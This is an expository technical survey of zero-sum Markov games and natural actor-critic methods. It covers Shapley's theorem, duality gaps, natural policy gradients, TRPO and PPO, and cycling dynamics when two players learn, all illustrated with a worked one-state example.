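# Natural Actor-Critic Methods for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games and Their Convergence Guarantees

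## Zero-sum Markov games and how far a policy is from equilibrium

A two-player zero-sum Markov game models two agents who act simultaneously in a shared environment, where their joint choice changes the environment and whatever one agent gains the other loses. Researchers use it to model board games, real-time strategy games and other contests that run over many rounds. Lloyd Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game. Mathematicians still call it a stochastic game, while machine learning researchers mostly call it a Markov game. If one player has no choices to make, the model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent in reinforcement learning.

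Natural actor-critic methods were first developed in that single-agent setting. The actor is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which the algorithm improves in small steps. The critic is an estimate of long-run payoff, which the algorithm uses to judge which changes would improve the policy. For one agent in a fixed environment, a policy that earns more is better, but against an opponent who is also learning, a policy may earn more only because the opponent is playing badly. The convergence theorems for games therefore concern equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, and they need an exact measure of how far a pair is from it.

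### Matrix games

The simplest zero-sum game lasts one round. The row player picks a row a of a payoff table M, and the column player simultaneously picks a column b. The column player then pays the row player M(a,b). Suppose each player picks H or T, and the payment is 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. A player who always picks the same action loses to any opponent who finds out, so both players do better to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. When the row player uses x and the column player uses y, the expected payoff to the row player is xᵀMy, the sum of x(a)·M(a,b)·y(b) over all pairs of actions.

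John von Neumann proved in 1928 that for every such table

max over x of (min over y of xᵀMy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀMy).

The left side is the most the row player can guarantee when announcing x first. The right side is the most the column player has to concede after announcing the best y. Since the two are equal, a player loses nothing by revealing optimal probabilities in advance, though an opponent could exploit knowing the sampled action. Their common value is the minimax value of the game, val(M). In the matching game it is 1/2, and both players optimally pick H half the time.

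The solution of a two-by-two game will be useful later. If the payoff table has rows (e, f) and (g, h) and both players have to mix, the value is (eh − fg)/(e + h − f − g). The row player picks the first row with probability (h − g)/(e + h − f − g), which makes the column player's expected loss the same for both columns.

### States, policies and values

A two-player zero-sum Markov game has finitely many states, with a matrix game in each, and the players' choices influence which state comes next. In state s, the maximising player chooses an action a from A options and the minimising player chooses an action b from B options, neither seeing the other's choice. The minimiser pays the maximiser a reward r(s,a,b) between 0 and 1, and play moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a,b). A reward k rounds ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

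A stationary policy assigns to each state one probability distribution over actions, whatever happened earlier. Write x for the maximiser's policy and y for the minimiser's. The value function V(s; x, y) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when play starts in s and the players follow x and y. It lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), a number that also indicates how far ahead the players effectively look: 2 rounds for γ = 0.5 and 100 rounds for γ = 0.99. The Q-function gives the same expected sum when the first pair of actions is a and b and the players follow x and y from then on:

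Q(s,a,b; x,y) = r(s,a,b) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a,b) · V(s′; x,y), summing over s′.

Averaging Q over the opponent's current policy gives one value for each of a player's own actions. A player needs only these marginalised Q-values to improve its policy against a fixed opponent.

Many papers instead study an episodic version, in which play stops after a horizon of H rounds and rewards are not discounted. Policies and values are then indexed by round, because the best choice with one round left may differ from the best with ten left.

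### Shapley's theorem

Shapley proved that every discounted game of this kind has a value and that both players have stationary optimal policies. His 1953 games had no discount factor but had a positive probability of ending after every round. Raghavan notes in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that the analysis is equivalent, because discounting by γ has the same effect on expected payoffs as ending the game with probability 1 − γ each round.

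The proof rests on an operator T that takes a guess v at the value of each state and returns a better one:

(Tv)(s) = val[ r(s,a,b) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a,b) · v(s′) ].

The bracket is a matrix game with A rows and B columns. Each entry is the immediate reward plus the future value under the guess, and T solves this game separately at every state. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, gives the three-step argument in modern notation.

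If every entry of a table changes by at most δ, its value val changes by at most δ, because the row player's old strategy still guarantees at least the old value minus δ, and the column player's old strategy still holds the row player to at most the old value plus δ. Now take two guesses v and w that differ by at most δ at every state. The tables that T builds from them differ by at most γδ in every entry, because T multiplies future values by γ. Hence Tv and Tw differ by at most γδ at every state. T is therefore a contraction, so applying it repeatedly from any starting guess converges to its unique fixed point v*. Each application multiplies the error by at most γ.

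It remains to show that each player can secure v*. Suppose the maximiser plays, in every state, an optimal mixed strategy of the matrix game built from v*. First consider a game that stops after t rounds, where the maximiser then receives a final payoff of γᵗv* evaluated at the state reached. Working backwards from the last round, the maximiser secures at least v*(s) from the starting state s. The real game differs from this one only after round t, and the difference is at most γᵗ/(1 − γ), which tends to zero as t grows, so the maximiser secures v*(s) in the real game too. The same argument from the other side shows that the minimiser can hold the payoff to v*(s). Neither player can improve this guarantee by using memory, so restricting both to stationary policies does not change the game's value.

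### A game with one live state

A small game makes all of this concrete, and the later sections return to it. It has one live state and γ = 1/2. Both players pick H or T. If both pick H, the maximiser gets 1 and play continues. If both pick T, the maximiser gets 1 and play ends. On a mismatch the maximiser gets 0 and play continues. When v is the value of being in the live state, the matrix game there is:

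| | minimiser picks H | minimiser picks T |
|---|---|---|
| maximiser picks H | 1 + v/2 | v/2 |
| maximiser picks T | v/2 | 1 |

The two-by-two formula gives its value as (1 + v/2 − v²/4)/(2 − v/2). Setting this equal to v gives v² − 6v + 4 = 0, whose root in the possible range from 0 to 2 is v* = 3 − √5, about 0.764. Each player picks H with probability (1 − v*/2)/(2 − v*/2), about 0.382. This is less than half, even though a match on H is worth more to the maximiser because play then continues. The minimiser avoids H because of this extra value, and the maximiser responds by also playing T more often.

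Applying Shapley's operator repeatedly, starting from v = 0, gives 0.500, 0.679, 0.737 and 0.756. By the theorem, the error at least halves each time. Here it falls to about 31 per cent of its previous size, because the discount factor of one half is multiplied by the probability that play continues, which is 0.618 near the solution, giving 0.309. The k-th number is also the value of the discounted game if play stops after k rounds. With one, two, three and four rounds left, the best probability of H is 0.500, 0.429, 0.398 and 0.387. Episodic policies need an index for the round because this probability changes with the number of rounds left, approaching 0.382 as that number grows.

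The iteration never reaches the exact value, because every number it produces is rational and 3 − √5 is irrational. Raghavan works through a similar game with the same discount factor, in which a match pays 3 or 1 and play stays in the live state, while a mismatch pays 0 and ends the game. Its value is (2√13 − 4)/3, about 1.07, which is also irrational, although the rewards and discount factor are rational. A one-shot matrix game with rational payoffs always has a rational value, which a linear program finds in finitely many steps. For Markov games in general, no finite sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can give the exact value, so theorems about solving them concern getting within some ε of it.

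Shapley's scheme keeps only the values from each step and discards the mixed strategies. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) sorts most algorithms for these games into value iteration, which includes Shapley's scheme, and policy iteration, which keeps the strategies. In Hoffman and Karp's version of policy iteration, which Raghavan describes, each step solves the matrix game for the minimiser's strategy only, finds the maximiser's best response to it over the entire infinite game, and uses the resulting payoff as the next guess. On the example this gives 1, 0.8, 0.769 and 0.765. These numbers converge faster than those from Shapley's scheme, and from above, because each is the worst-case payoff of the minimiser's current policy. The procedure gives no comparable figure for the maximiser, and the learning algorithms derived from it have the same asymmetry.

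### The duality gap

A pair (x*, y*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every state s and all alternative policies x and y,

V(s; x, y*) ≤ V(s; x*, y*) ≤ V(s; x*, y).

A game may have several equilibria, but they all have the same value, V*(s). In the example, the only equilibrium has both players picking H with probability 0.382.

The payoff of a pair of policies is a poor guide to how far the pair is from equilibrium. Suppose both players pick H half the time. The expected reward per round is 1/2 and play continues with probability 3/4, so the payoff V satisfies V = 1/2 + (1/2)(3/4)V, which gives 0.8. This is more than the value of the game, but a minimiser who switched to always picking T would cut the payoff to 2/3, while one who always picked H would raise it to 1.

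To find a worst case like this, fix one player's policy and let the other respond optimally. What remains is a Markov decision process, in which some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, so in the example it is enough to try "always H" and "always T". The duality gap of a pair (x, y) compares the two worst cases:

Gap(x,y) = max over s of [ max over x′ of V(s; x′, y) − min over y′ of V(s; x, y′) ].

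For the half-and-half pair, the first term is 1, because a maximiser who always picks H earns 1 against that minimiser, and the second is 2/3, so the gap is 1/3. This gap is the sum of what each player could gain over the current payoff by switching alone, which is 0.2 for the maximiser and 0.133 for the minimiser. It is also the sum of how much worse each player's worst case is than the value of the game, which is 0.097 for the maximiser and 0.236 for the minimiser. Each of these last two amounts is called a one-sided gap, or the exploitability of that player's policy. It depends only on that player's policy, whereas a player's gain from switching depends on both policies.

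The table shows the gap for several pairs in which both players pick H with the same probability.

| Probability of H | Payoff | Maximiser's worst case | Minimiser's worst case | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.382 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.000 |
| 0.4 | 0.765 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

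At 0.4 the payoff is right to within 0.001, but the gap is 0.05. A theorem that bounds only the error in the payoff is therefore much weaker than one that bounds the gap, and a theorem that bounds one player's exploitability gives no guarantee for the other player's policy. Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, mark several earlier results as one-sided for this reason. Papers also differ in whether they take the worst starting state, as above, or average over a given distribution of starting states, though this distinction disappears when there is only one live state.

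The example also shows why learning in a Markov game is harder than learning in a matrix game. In a matrix game, mixing two actions equally earns the average of what each earns alone. Here, against a minimiser who picks H half the time, always picking H earns 1 and always picking T earns 0.667, but mixing them equally earns 0.8, below the average of 0.833. This is because picking T shortens the game, which affects how much the maximiser can earn from H. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that V is in general not bilinear in the two policies, that is, not linear in each with the other fixed, so von Neumann's theorem does not apply to it directly. Shapley's proof avoids this problem by applying the theorem only within each state, with the value of future play held at a fixed guess. A method that takes gradient steps on V works with V directly, so it cannot avoid the problem this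 way. In the example, whenever the minimiser picks T less than 61.8 per cent of the time, the maximiser's payoff is a convex function of its own probability of H, rather than the concave function that suits maximisation.

One can still bound the gap state by state, using the matrix games that the learner builds at each state from its value estimate. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, bounds the duality gap by 2/(1 − γ)² times the sum of two errors. The first is the largest duality gap of the policies in these local games, and the second is the amount by which Shapley's operator changes the value estimate. Zhang multiplies all payoffs in the local games by 1 − γ, so that values lie between 0 and 1. With the exact values of the example, the second error is zero and the half-and-half pair has a local gap of 0.0955, so the bound is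 8 × 0.0955 = 0.764, a little over twice the true gap of 0.333. The coefficient grows quickly with the horizon, from 8 at γ = 0.5 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99.

### Counting iterations and counting samples

Convergence results bound either iteration complexity or sample complexity. Iteration complexity is the number of updates an algorithm needs to bring the gap below ε when it has exact values, which requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities. Sample complexity is the number of observed transitions it needs when it has to estimate those values from play. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines sample complexity as the minimum number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below the chosen threshold.

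Iteration counts are comparable only if the iterations are the same kind of step. Shapley's operator brings the value estimate within ε after at most about log(1/((1 − γ)ε))/(1 − γ) applications, but each application solves a matrix game to optimality at every state. Cen and colleagues count steps that take much less computation, in which each player adjusts its probabilities once. Their algorithm needs on the order of S/((1 − γ)⁵ε) such steps for S states, up to logarithmic factors. The power of 1 − γ matters as much as the power of ε, since 1/(1 − γ)⁵ is 32 for γ = 0.5 and ten billion for γ = 0.99.

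Sample counts depend on where the data come from. Chen and colleagues distinguish a generative model (a simulator that returns a next state for any chosen state and actions), online learning, in which the agent sees only the results of its own play, and offline learning from a fixed log. With a simulator, Ding gives a theorem for the episodic game in which one estimates the transition probabilities from order H⁴/ε² draws, up to a logarithmic factor, for each round, state and action pair, then solves the estimated game backwards from the last round. The total number of draws grows with A × B, the number of action pairs. Chen and colleagues show that growth with A + B suffices, and prove a matching lower bound. With 100 actions per player, A + B is 200, while A × B is 10,000. The smaller total is possible because a player needs only marginalised Q-values, one for each of its own actions.

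*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) lists both model-based and model-free methods that attain the optimal order of 1/ε² in the accuracy ε when the model is unknown. The task is harder for learners who see only their own actions and payoffs along a single run of play, and the best rate in that setting is Zhang's, of order 1/ε⁴ transitions. For ε = 0.01, ignoring all other factors, these orders come to 10,000 and 100 million. Much of the work on the theory of actor-critic methods for games aims to lower such exponents while keeping the conditions that make learning difficult.

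### Related kinds of game

Chess and Go are turn-based games, which *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* describes as the subclass of simultaneous-move games in which each state belongs to one player, who alone chooses an action there. The matrix at each state then has a single row or a single column, randomising is unnecessary, and a game with rational data has a rational value. In the example, the order of play greatly affects the value. If the maximiser had to move first in each round, the minimiser would mismatch forever and the value would be 0. If the minimiser had to move first, it would pick T, the maximiser would match, and the value would be 1. With simultaneous play, the value is 0.764.

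Poker falls outside the model for a different reason. Its players hold private cards, whereas in a Markov game both players see the state and only the opponent's choice in the current round is hidden. Researchers usually describe games with private knowledge, called imperfect-information games, as trees in which every sequence of moves leads to its own node. Ding contrasts this with Markov games, where many different pasts may lead to the same state. Algorithms for trees typically scale with the number of information sets (groups of positions that a player cannot tell apart), which generally grows exponentially with the length of the game. A Markov game needs only one policy per state, however play got there. Neural networks trained by self-play have tackled both kinds of game.

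In a general-sum game each player has its own reward function, and one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Stationary equilibria still exist, by an extension of Shapley's theorem that Raghavan credits to Fink and, independently, to Takahashi. But different equilibria can give the players different payoffs, so there is no single value against which to measure a policy's shortfall, and a policy from one equilibrium may do badly against a policy from another. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, any equilibrium policy of the maximiser forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of the minimiser, so two learners can each aim at an equilibrium without agreeing on which one.

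## Natural policy gradient and actor-critic for one learner and for two

When one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces a Markov decision process, which the natural policy gradient solves quickly. The proof requires the environment to stay fixed, so specific steps fail when both players learn. We first fix the minimiser's policy y and let only the maximiser's policy x learn.

### The policy gradient

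A policy gradient method writes the policy as a function of adjustable parameters θ and moves θ in the direction that raises the payoff V. The simplest version, the tabular softmax policy, has one parameter for every state and action:

x(a|s) = exp(θ(s,a)) / Σ exp(θ(s,a′)), summing over all actions a′.

Any values of θ give valid probabilities. With two actions, the logarithm of the odds of H against T is θ(H) − θ(T).

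Changing the probability of an action in one state changes the reward there and also how often the player visits later states. The policy gradient theorem, which Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, trace to work by Williams and by Sutton and colleagues in the 1990s, accounts for both effects:

∇V = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ ∇log x(a|s) · Q(s,a) ].

Here Q(s,a) is the expected payoff of taking action a in state s and following x afterwards. The expectation is over actions a drawn from x and states s drawn from the discounted visitation distribution d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s). The formula contains no derivative of d, so a learner can estimate the gradient from its own play without knowing the transition probabilities.

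Subtracting V(s) from Q(s,a) leaves the gradient unchanged, because the probabilities in a state always sum to 1. What remains is the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the amount by which an action beats the policy's own average. For the softmax policy the theorem then becomes

∂V/∂θ(s,a) = d(s) · x(a|s) · A(s,a) / (1 − γ).

The factors d(s) and x(a|s) make the gradient tiny for a good action that the policy rarely picks, or that belongs to a rarely visited state, however large its advantage. Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, gave an example with two states, in which staying in the first gives a reward of 1, staying in the second gives 2, and moving between them gives 0. The initial policy spent 80 per cent of its time in the first state, so with the ordinary gradient it learned to stay there sooner than it learned to stay in the second. Visits to the second state fell to about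 one step in ten million, and the average reward stayed at 1 for a long time.

Agarwal and colleagues prove a general version for a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end. If the policy picks the right action with probability below one quarter in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). The shortfall in payoff still grows in proportion to H, so even exact gradients are of little use.

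### Why the natural gradient is multiplicative weights

Kakade's remedy was to measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy, instead of by how much it changes θ. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the states that the policy visits. For a small parameter change Δ it is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix:

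F = E[ ∇log x(a|s) · ∇log x(a|s)ᵀ ].

The natural gradient F⁻¹∇V is the direction of the step Δ that maximises the first-order gain ∇V·Δ under a limit on ½ΔᵀFΔ. For a softmax policy, F has no inverse because adding a constant to every parameter in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the method uses a pseudo-inverse instead.

With a tabular softmax one can solve for the step by hand. Differentiating log x(a|s) with respect to θ(s,a′) gives 1 − x(a′|s) if a = a′ and −x(a′|s) otherwise, and parameters of other states have no effect. F therefore splits into a separate block for each state. The natural gradient is a vector w with Fw = ∇V, which in state s reads

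d(s) · x(a|s) · [ w(s,a) − Σ x(a′|s)·w(s,a′) ] = d(s) · x(a|s) · A(s,a) / (1 − γ).

The troublesome factors d(s) and x(a|s) appear on both sides and cancel. The advantage averages to zero under the policy, so w(s,a) = A(s,a)/(1 − γ) solves the equation. Any other solution differs from it by a constant in each state, which the softmax ignores. A step of size η thus adds ηA(s,a)/(1 − γ) to each parameter, and taking exponentials gives

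x_new(a|s) = x(a|s) · exp(η·A(s,a)/(1 − γ)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the multiplicative weights update, which researchers in online learning had studied long before. Writing Q in place of A gives the same policy, because V(s) is the same for every action and disappears into Z(s).

In the example game, suppose both players pick H half the time. The payoff is 0.8, and the maximiser's Q-values are 0.9 for H and 0.7 for T, so the advantages are 0.1 and −0.1. With η/(1 − γ) = 1, the natural step raises the log-odds of H by 0.2, which takes its probability from 0.5 to 0.550. An ordinary gradient step with the same η raises the log-odds by only 0.08. Against this fixed minimiser the best policy is to always pick H, and the gap between the two steps grows as the maximiser learns this. By the time it picks H 98 per cent of the time, the ordinary step is about one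 twenty-sixth of the natural one.

In Kakade's two-state problem, the natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner than the ordinary gradient. On Tetris, it improved the policy dramatically while the ordinary gradient did poorly, although on a smaller board the ordinary gradient eventually caught up.

### The critic

The update needs Q-values, which a learner without a model has to estimate. Most critics use temporal-difference learning. The critic keeps an estimate v(s) of the payoff from each state. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, it computes the temporal-difference error

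δ = r + γ·v(s′) − v(s)

and adds β·δ to v(s), for a small step size β. If the estimate is right, δ averages to zero over the policy's actions, and its average after one particular action a is exactly the advantage A(s,a). One number therefore serves both to correct the critic and to inform the actor. In the example, with both players at one half and an estimate v for the live state, the average error is 0.5 − 0.625v, which is zero at the true payoff, 0.8.

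Each change of policy changes the payoff that the critic estimates. In the example with β = 0.1, an average update removes only 6.25 per cent of the critic's error, so if the true payoff drifts steadily, the estimate ends up trailing it by about 16 times the drift per update. A full natural step moves the payoff by 0.016. If the actor took one such step per transition, the policy would change a great deal before the critic's estimate reflected much of the change in payoff. An actor a hundred times slower would leave the estimate trailing by about 0.003.

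Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed actor-critic methods as two-timescale algorithms, in which the critic learns by temporal differences and the actor follows an approximate gradient. The ratio of the critic's step size to the actor's grows without limit as learning proceeds, so the policy is almost fixed on the critic's timescale. The journal version, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, extends the analysis to continuous states and actions.

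Standard actor-critic methods update the critic faster than the actor. This imitates policy iteration, which evaluates a policy fully before improving it. *Actor-critic Or Critic-actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) proves that the reversed order also converges. The reversed order imitates value iteration, with a fast actor that nearly optimises against a slowly changing value estimate. In the paper's experiments, it matched the standard order in accuracy and computing effort. Several methods for two learners use the reversed order.

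### Natural actor-critic

Forming and inverting F takes a lot of computation when there are many parameters. Kakade's main theorem shows how to find the natural gradient without doing either. The method fits a critic that is linear in the features ∇log x(a|s), with weights w, to the Q-values by least squares on the states and actions that the policy visits. The best-fitting w satisfies Fw = ∇V, and so equals the natural gradient, up to a constant factor. The actor then adds a multiple of w to its own parameters. Konda and Tsitsiklis had arrived at the same features from the ordinary gradient. The formula for ∇V averages the product of Q and ∇log x, so any part of Q that these features cannot express has no effect on the gradient.

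Peters and Schaal (2008) turned this into the natural actor-critic algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as fitting the critic with least-squares temporal differences, which solve directly for the weights instead of approaching them in small steps. This adds another approximation, because the method also assumes that the value function is linear in some chosen features. The theory that followed in 2009 was asymptotic and gave no bound on how long learning takes.

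### TRPO and PPO

Two widely used algorithms for training neural-network policies approximate the same step. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO; Schulman et al., 2015) maximises the estimated gain subject to a hard limit on the KL divergence from the old policy. Approximating the gain to first order and the divergence to second order gives the natural gradient direction, and the limit sets the step length. TRPO then searches along this direction for a step that actually increases the estimated gain. In the example, a limit of 0.005 on the divergence in the live state reproduces the step from 0.5 to 0.550.

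Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, drops the Fisher matrix and takes ordinary gradient steps on an objective that stops rewarding change once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a fixed range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. If H starts at probability 0.5, the incentive to raise it ends at 0.6. Given enough gradient steps, PPO would go to about 0.6 whether the advantage was 0.1 or 0.001, whereas a natural step shrinks in proportion to the advantage. A 2026 University of Washington lecture on policy optimisation lists TRPO and PPO among the methods that most of deep reinforcement learning uses. The theorems below cover the exact tabular update and apply to TRPO and PPO only by analogy.

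### What one learner can guarantee

The payoff is not a concave function of the policy parameters, so in general gradient methods can promise only to reach a point where the gradient vanishes. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless prove that the natural gradient, starting from uniform probabilities and using exact values, finds the best policy. After T updates the shortfall is at most

log A / (ηT) + 1 / ((1 − γ)²T),

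where A is the number of actions. The bound does not depend on the number of states.

The proof has three steps, and all of them matter for games. The first uses an identity, the performance difference lemma, which expresses the gap between two policies through the advantages of one of them:

V* − V_t = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Σ x*(a|s)·A_t(s,a) ].

Here x* is the best policy, V_t and A_t are the payoff and advantages after t updates, and the expectation runs over the states that x* visits. The second step substitutes the update rule, under which ηA_t/(1 − γ) equals log(x_{t+1}/x_t) + log Z_t. This turns the gap into

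V* − V_t = (1/η) · E[ KL(x*‖x_t) − KL(x*‖x_{t+1}) + log Z_t ].

Summing over all T updates cancels the KL terms in pairs and leaves at most log A. The third step bounds the log Z_t terms by showing that every update raises the payoff, from any starting distribution, by at least (1 − γ)/η times the average of log Z_t, which is never negative. The payoff can rise by at most 1/(1 − γ) in total, so the sum of these terms is also bounded. Since the payoff never falls, the last policy is at least as good as the average one, and dividing by T gives the theorem.

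In the example with the minimiser fixed at one half, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 after 539 updates, but it actually takes 17. Once the maximiser mostly picks H, the log-odds grow by nearly 0.25 per update, so the shortfall shrinks by about 22 per cent each time, which is much faster than 1/T. The later paper *On The Linear Convergence Of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm* (2021) explains this by proving that the constant-step method eventually converges geometrically, and it improves the rate further with adaptive steps. *Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Log Linear Policies* (2022) extends geometric convergence to policies that are softmax functions of a limited set of features.

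Entropy regularisation gives a linear rate from the first update. It adds −τ·log x(a|s) to each reward, a bonus for randomness weighted by the temperature τ. Cen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, show that the natural gradient step becomes

x_new(a|s) ∝ x(a|s)^(1 − ητ/(1 − γ)) · exp(η·Q_τ(s,a)/(1 − γ)),

where Q_τ includes the future bonuses. The exponent on the old probability is below 1, which pulls the policy towards uniform, and the error shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ητ per update. If the critic's values are off by up to some δ, convergence continues at the same rate until it reaches an error floor proportional to δ. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) obtains a linear rate for softmax policies built on features, up to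 the error of the approximation, and notes that the result extends to a temporal-difference critic.

The table compares the guarantees when values are exact. S is the number of states, D measures how badly the starting distribution covers the states that the best policy visits, and ρ_min is the smallest starting probability of any state. The last three rows omit logarithmic factors in the other quantities, and the last two measure accuracy in the regularised problem.

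| Update | Published | Updates to reach accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient with a penalty on small probabilities | 2019 | 320·S²A²D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |
| Natural gradient, constant step | 2019 | 2 / ((1 − γ)²ε) |
| Natural gradient, best step found by line search | 2020 | log(1/ε) / ((1 − γ)·ρ_min) |
| Natural gradient with entropy, step η | 2020 | log(1/ε) / (ητ) |
| Natural gradient with entropy, η = (1 − γ)/τ | 2020 | log(1/ε) / (1 − γ) |

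With 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and D = 1 (its best possible value), the first bound is about 3 × 10¹⁶ updates and the second is 2,000.

The linear rates need some care because the regularised optimum can fall short of the true one by up to τ·log A/(1 − γ). Reaching accuracy ε in the original problem therefore requires a τ proportional to ε, and at a fixed step η the bound log(1/ε)/(ητ) is then no better than 1/ε. The last row avoids this by letting η grow as τ shrinks, but this makes the policy change abruptly. In the example with ε = 0.01, Cen and colleagues' recommended temperature is 0.0018, and a single update from a probability of one half makes the odds of H about e¹¹¹ to 1. This is almost exactly policy iteration, which is harmless when the environment is fixed.

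### Adding the opponent

Now let the minimiser learn as well. Each player's Q-value becomes a marginalised Q-value. For the maximiser it is

q_x(s,a) = Σ y(b|s)·Q(s,a,b; x,y), summing over b,

and for the minimiser, q_y(s,b) averages over x in the same way. The derivation of the natural gradient goes through unchanged for each player, with a minus sign for the minimiser:

x_new(a|s) ∝ x(a|s)·exp(η·q_x(s,a)/(1 − γ)),
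y_new(b|s) ∝ y(b|s)·exp(−η·q_y(s,b)/(1 − γ)).

A critic need not know the opponent's policy to estimate these values, since the opponent's choices during play do the averaging.

In the example, both players start with probability one half on each action and take one step with η/(1 − γ) = 1. For each player, the marginalised Q-values are 0.9 for H and 0.7 for T, so the maximiser's probability of H rises to 0.550 and the minimiser's falls to 0.450. The payoff would have risen from 0.8 to 0.816 if only the maximiser had moved, and fallen to 0.784 if only the minimiser had moved. When both move, it falls to 0.794.

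The one-learner theorem guarantees that this update raises the maximiser's payoff by at least 0.005, but the payoff drops by 0.006. The third step of the proof fails because it compares the payoffs of two successive policies in the same environment, while the maximiser's environment now includes y, which changed between the two measurements. Once the payoff can fall, the sum of the log Z_t is no longer guaranteed to be at most 1/(1 − γ), and the last policy may be worse than the average.

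The first two steps are also affected. With one learner, the best policy x* is a fixed target, but the best response to the minimiser changes as the minimiser learns. An equilibrium policy could serve as a fixed target, but the states it visits still depend on the opponent, so the KL terms are weighted differently at each update and no longer cancel in pairs. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, identify this non-stationarity as the reason the single-agent convergence proof does not apply directly.

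The opponent's updates also affect the critic. After the joint step, the maximiser's marginalised Q-values are 0.847 for H and 0.728 for T. The advantage of H over T has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.119, although it would have grown slightly if the minimiser's policy had not changed. A single learner can keep its critic accurate by updating its actor slowly, but with two learners a player's critic may become inaccurate even when its own actor is fixed, so its accuracy also depends on how fast the opponent's policy changes.

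Following the gradient also does not necessarily bring a player closer to equilibrium. The maximiser's equilibrium probability of H is 0.382, but the step moved it from 0.5 to 0.550 because H is the better action against the current minimiser. The maximiser's exploitability rose from 0.097 to 0.143. The minimiser moved toward its equilibrium strategy, and its exploitability fell from 0.236 to 0.136, so the duality gap still shrank from 0.333 to 0.279. The balance between these two changes could differ from another starting point.

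The faster one-learner results do not carry over to two learners either. The 22 per cent shrinkage came from a persistent advantage of H over T, which pushed the policy towards a deterministic optimum. At a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player uses have the same marginalised Q-value, so no such advantage remains to drive convergence. The very large steps that gave one learner its best entropy-regularised rate are harmful with two. If both players start at probability one half, a step at temperature 0.0018 would make the maximiser play H and the minimiser play T almost with certainty, and the duality gap would rise from 0.333 to about 1.

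Methods for two learners differ mainly in what they hold fixed so that some part of the one-learner argument applies again. Zhao and colleagues alternate between solving the matrix games at a fixed value estimate and updating that estimate. Cen and colleagues (2022) update both policies at every step but change the critic's values slowly, so that the players face nearly the same matrix game from one step to the next. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) gives each player two critics, a fast one that tracks immediate payoffs and a slow one that estimates long-term value. These designs all reduce the problem, at least approximately, to two learners playing a fixed matrix game. In that game the KL terms again cancel for any fixed target, but each learner's payoffs still shift with the other's policy.

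## Why two learners cycle, and how optimism and entropy stop it

When both players follow multiplicative weights, their policies circle the equilibrium and drift away from it, even in a fixed matrix game. The average of the policies they have played still approaches the equilibrium. Two changes to the update stop the drift. Optimism makes each player act on a prediction of the opponent's next move, and entropy regularization rewards each player for randomness.

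### Circling on the payoff xy

The drift already appears when x and y are single numbers of any size. The maximiser picks x, the minimiser picks y, and the payoff is xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The derivative of the payoff is y with respect to x and x with respect to y, so when both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time,

x_new = x + ηy, y_new = y − ηx.

Squaring both equations and adding them cancels the cross terms and leaves

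x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step. With η = 0.1, it grows 1.64-fold in 100 steps. The gradient is always perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so each step is tangent to a circle around the equilibrium and ends outside it. With a smaller η, the distance still grows, but more slowly.

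Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) used this example in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* to explain why these networks, which train an image generator against a detector of fake images, often oscillate. They also analysed players who take turns, so that y reacts to the new x. The distance then stays within fixed bounds but does not shrink to zero.

### Multiplicative weights drifts outwards too

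Policies are probabilities, so they cannot run off to infinity, but they can run to the boundary, where a player almost never uses some action. The KL terms from the one-learner proof show why they do. For a payoff table M, the maximiser's update is x_{t+1}(a) = x_t(a)·exp(η(My_t)(a))/Z_t. For any fixed policy x′ it follows that

KL(x′‖x_{t+1}) − KL(x′‖x_t) = log Z_t − η·x′ᵀMy_t.

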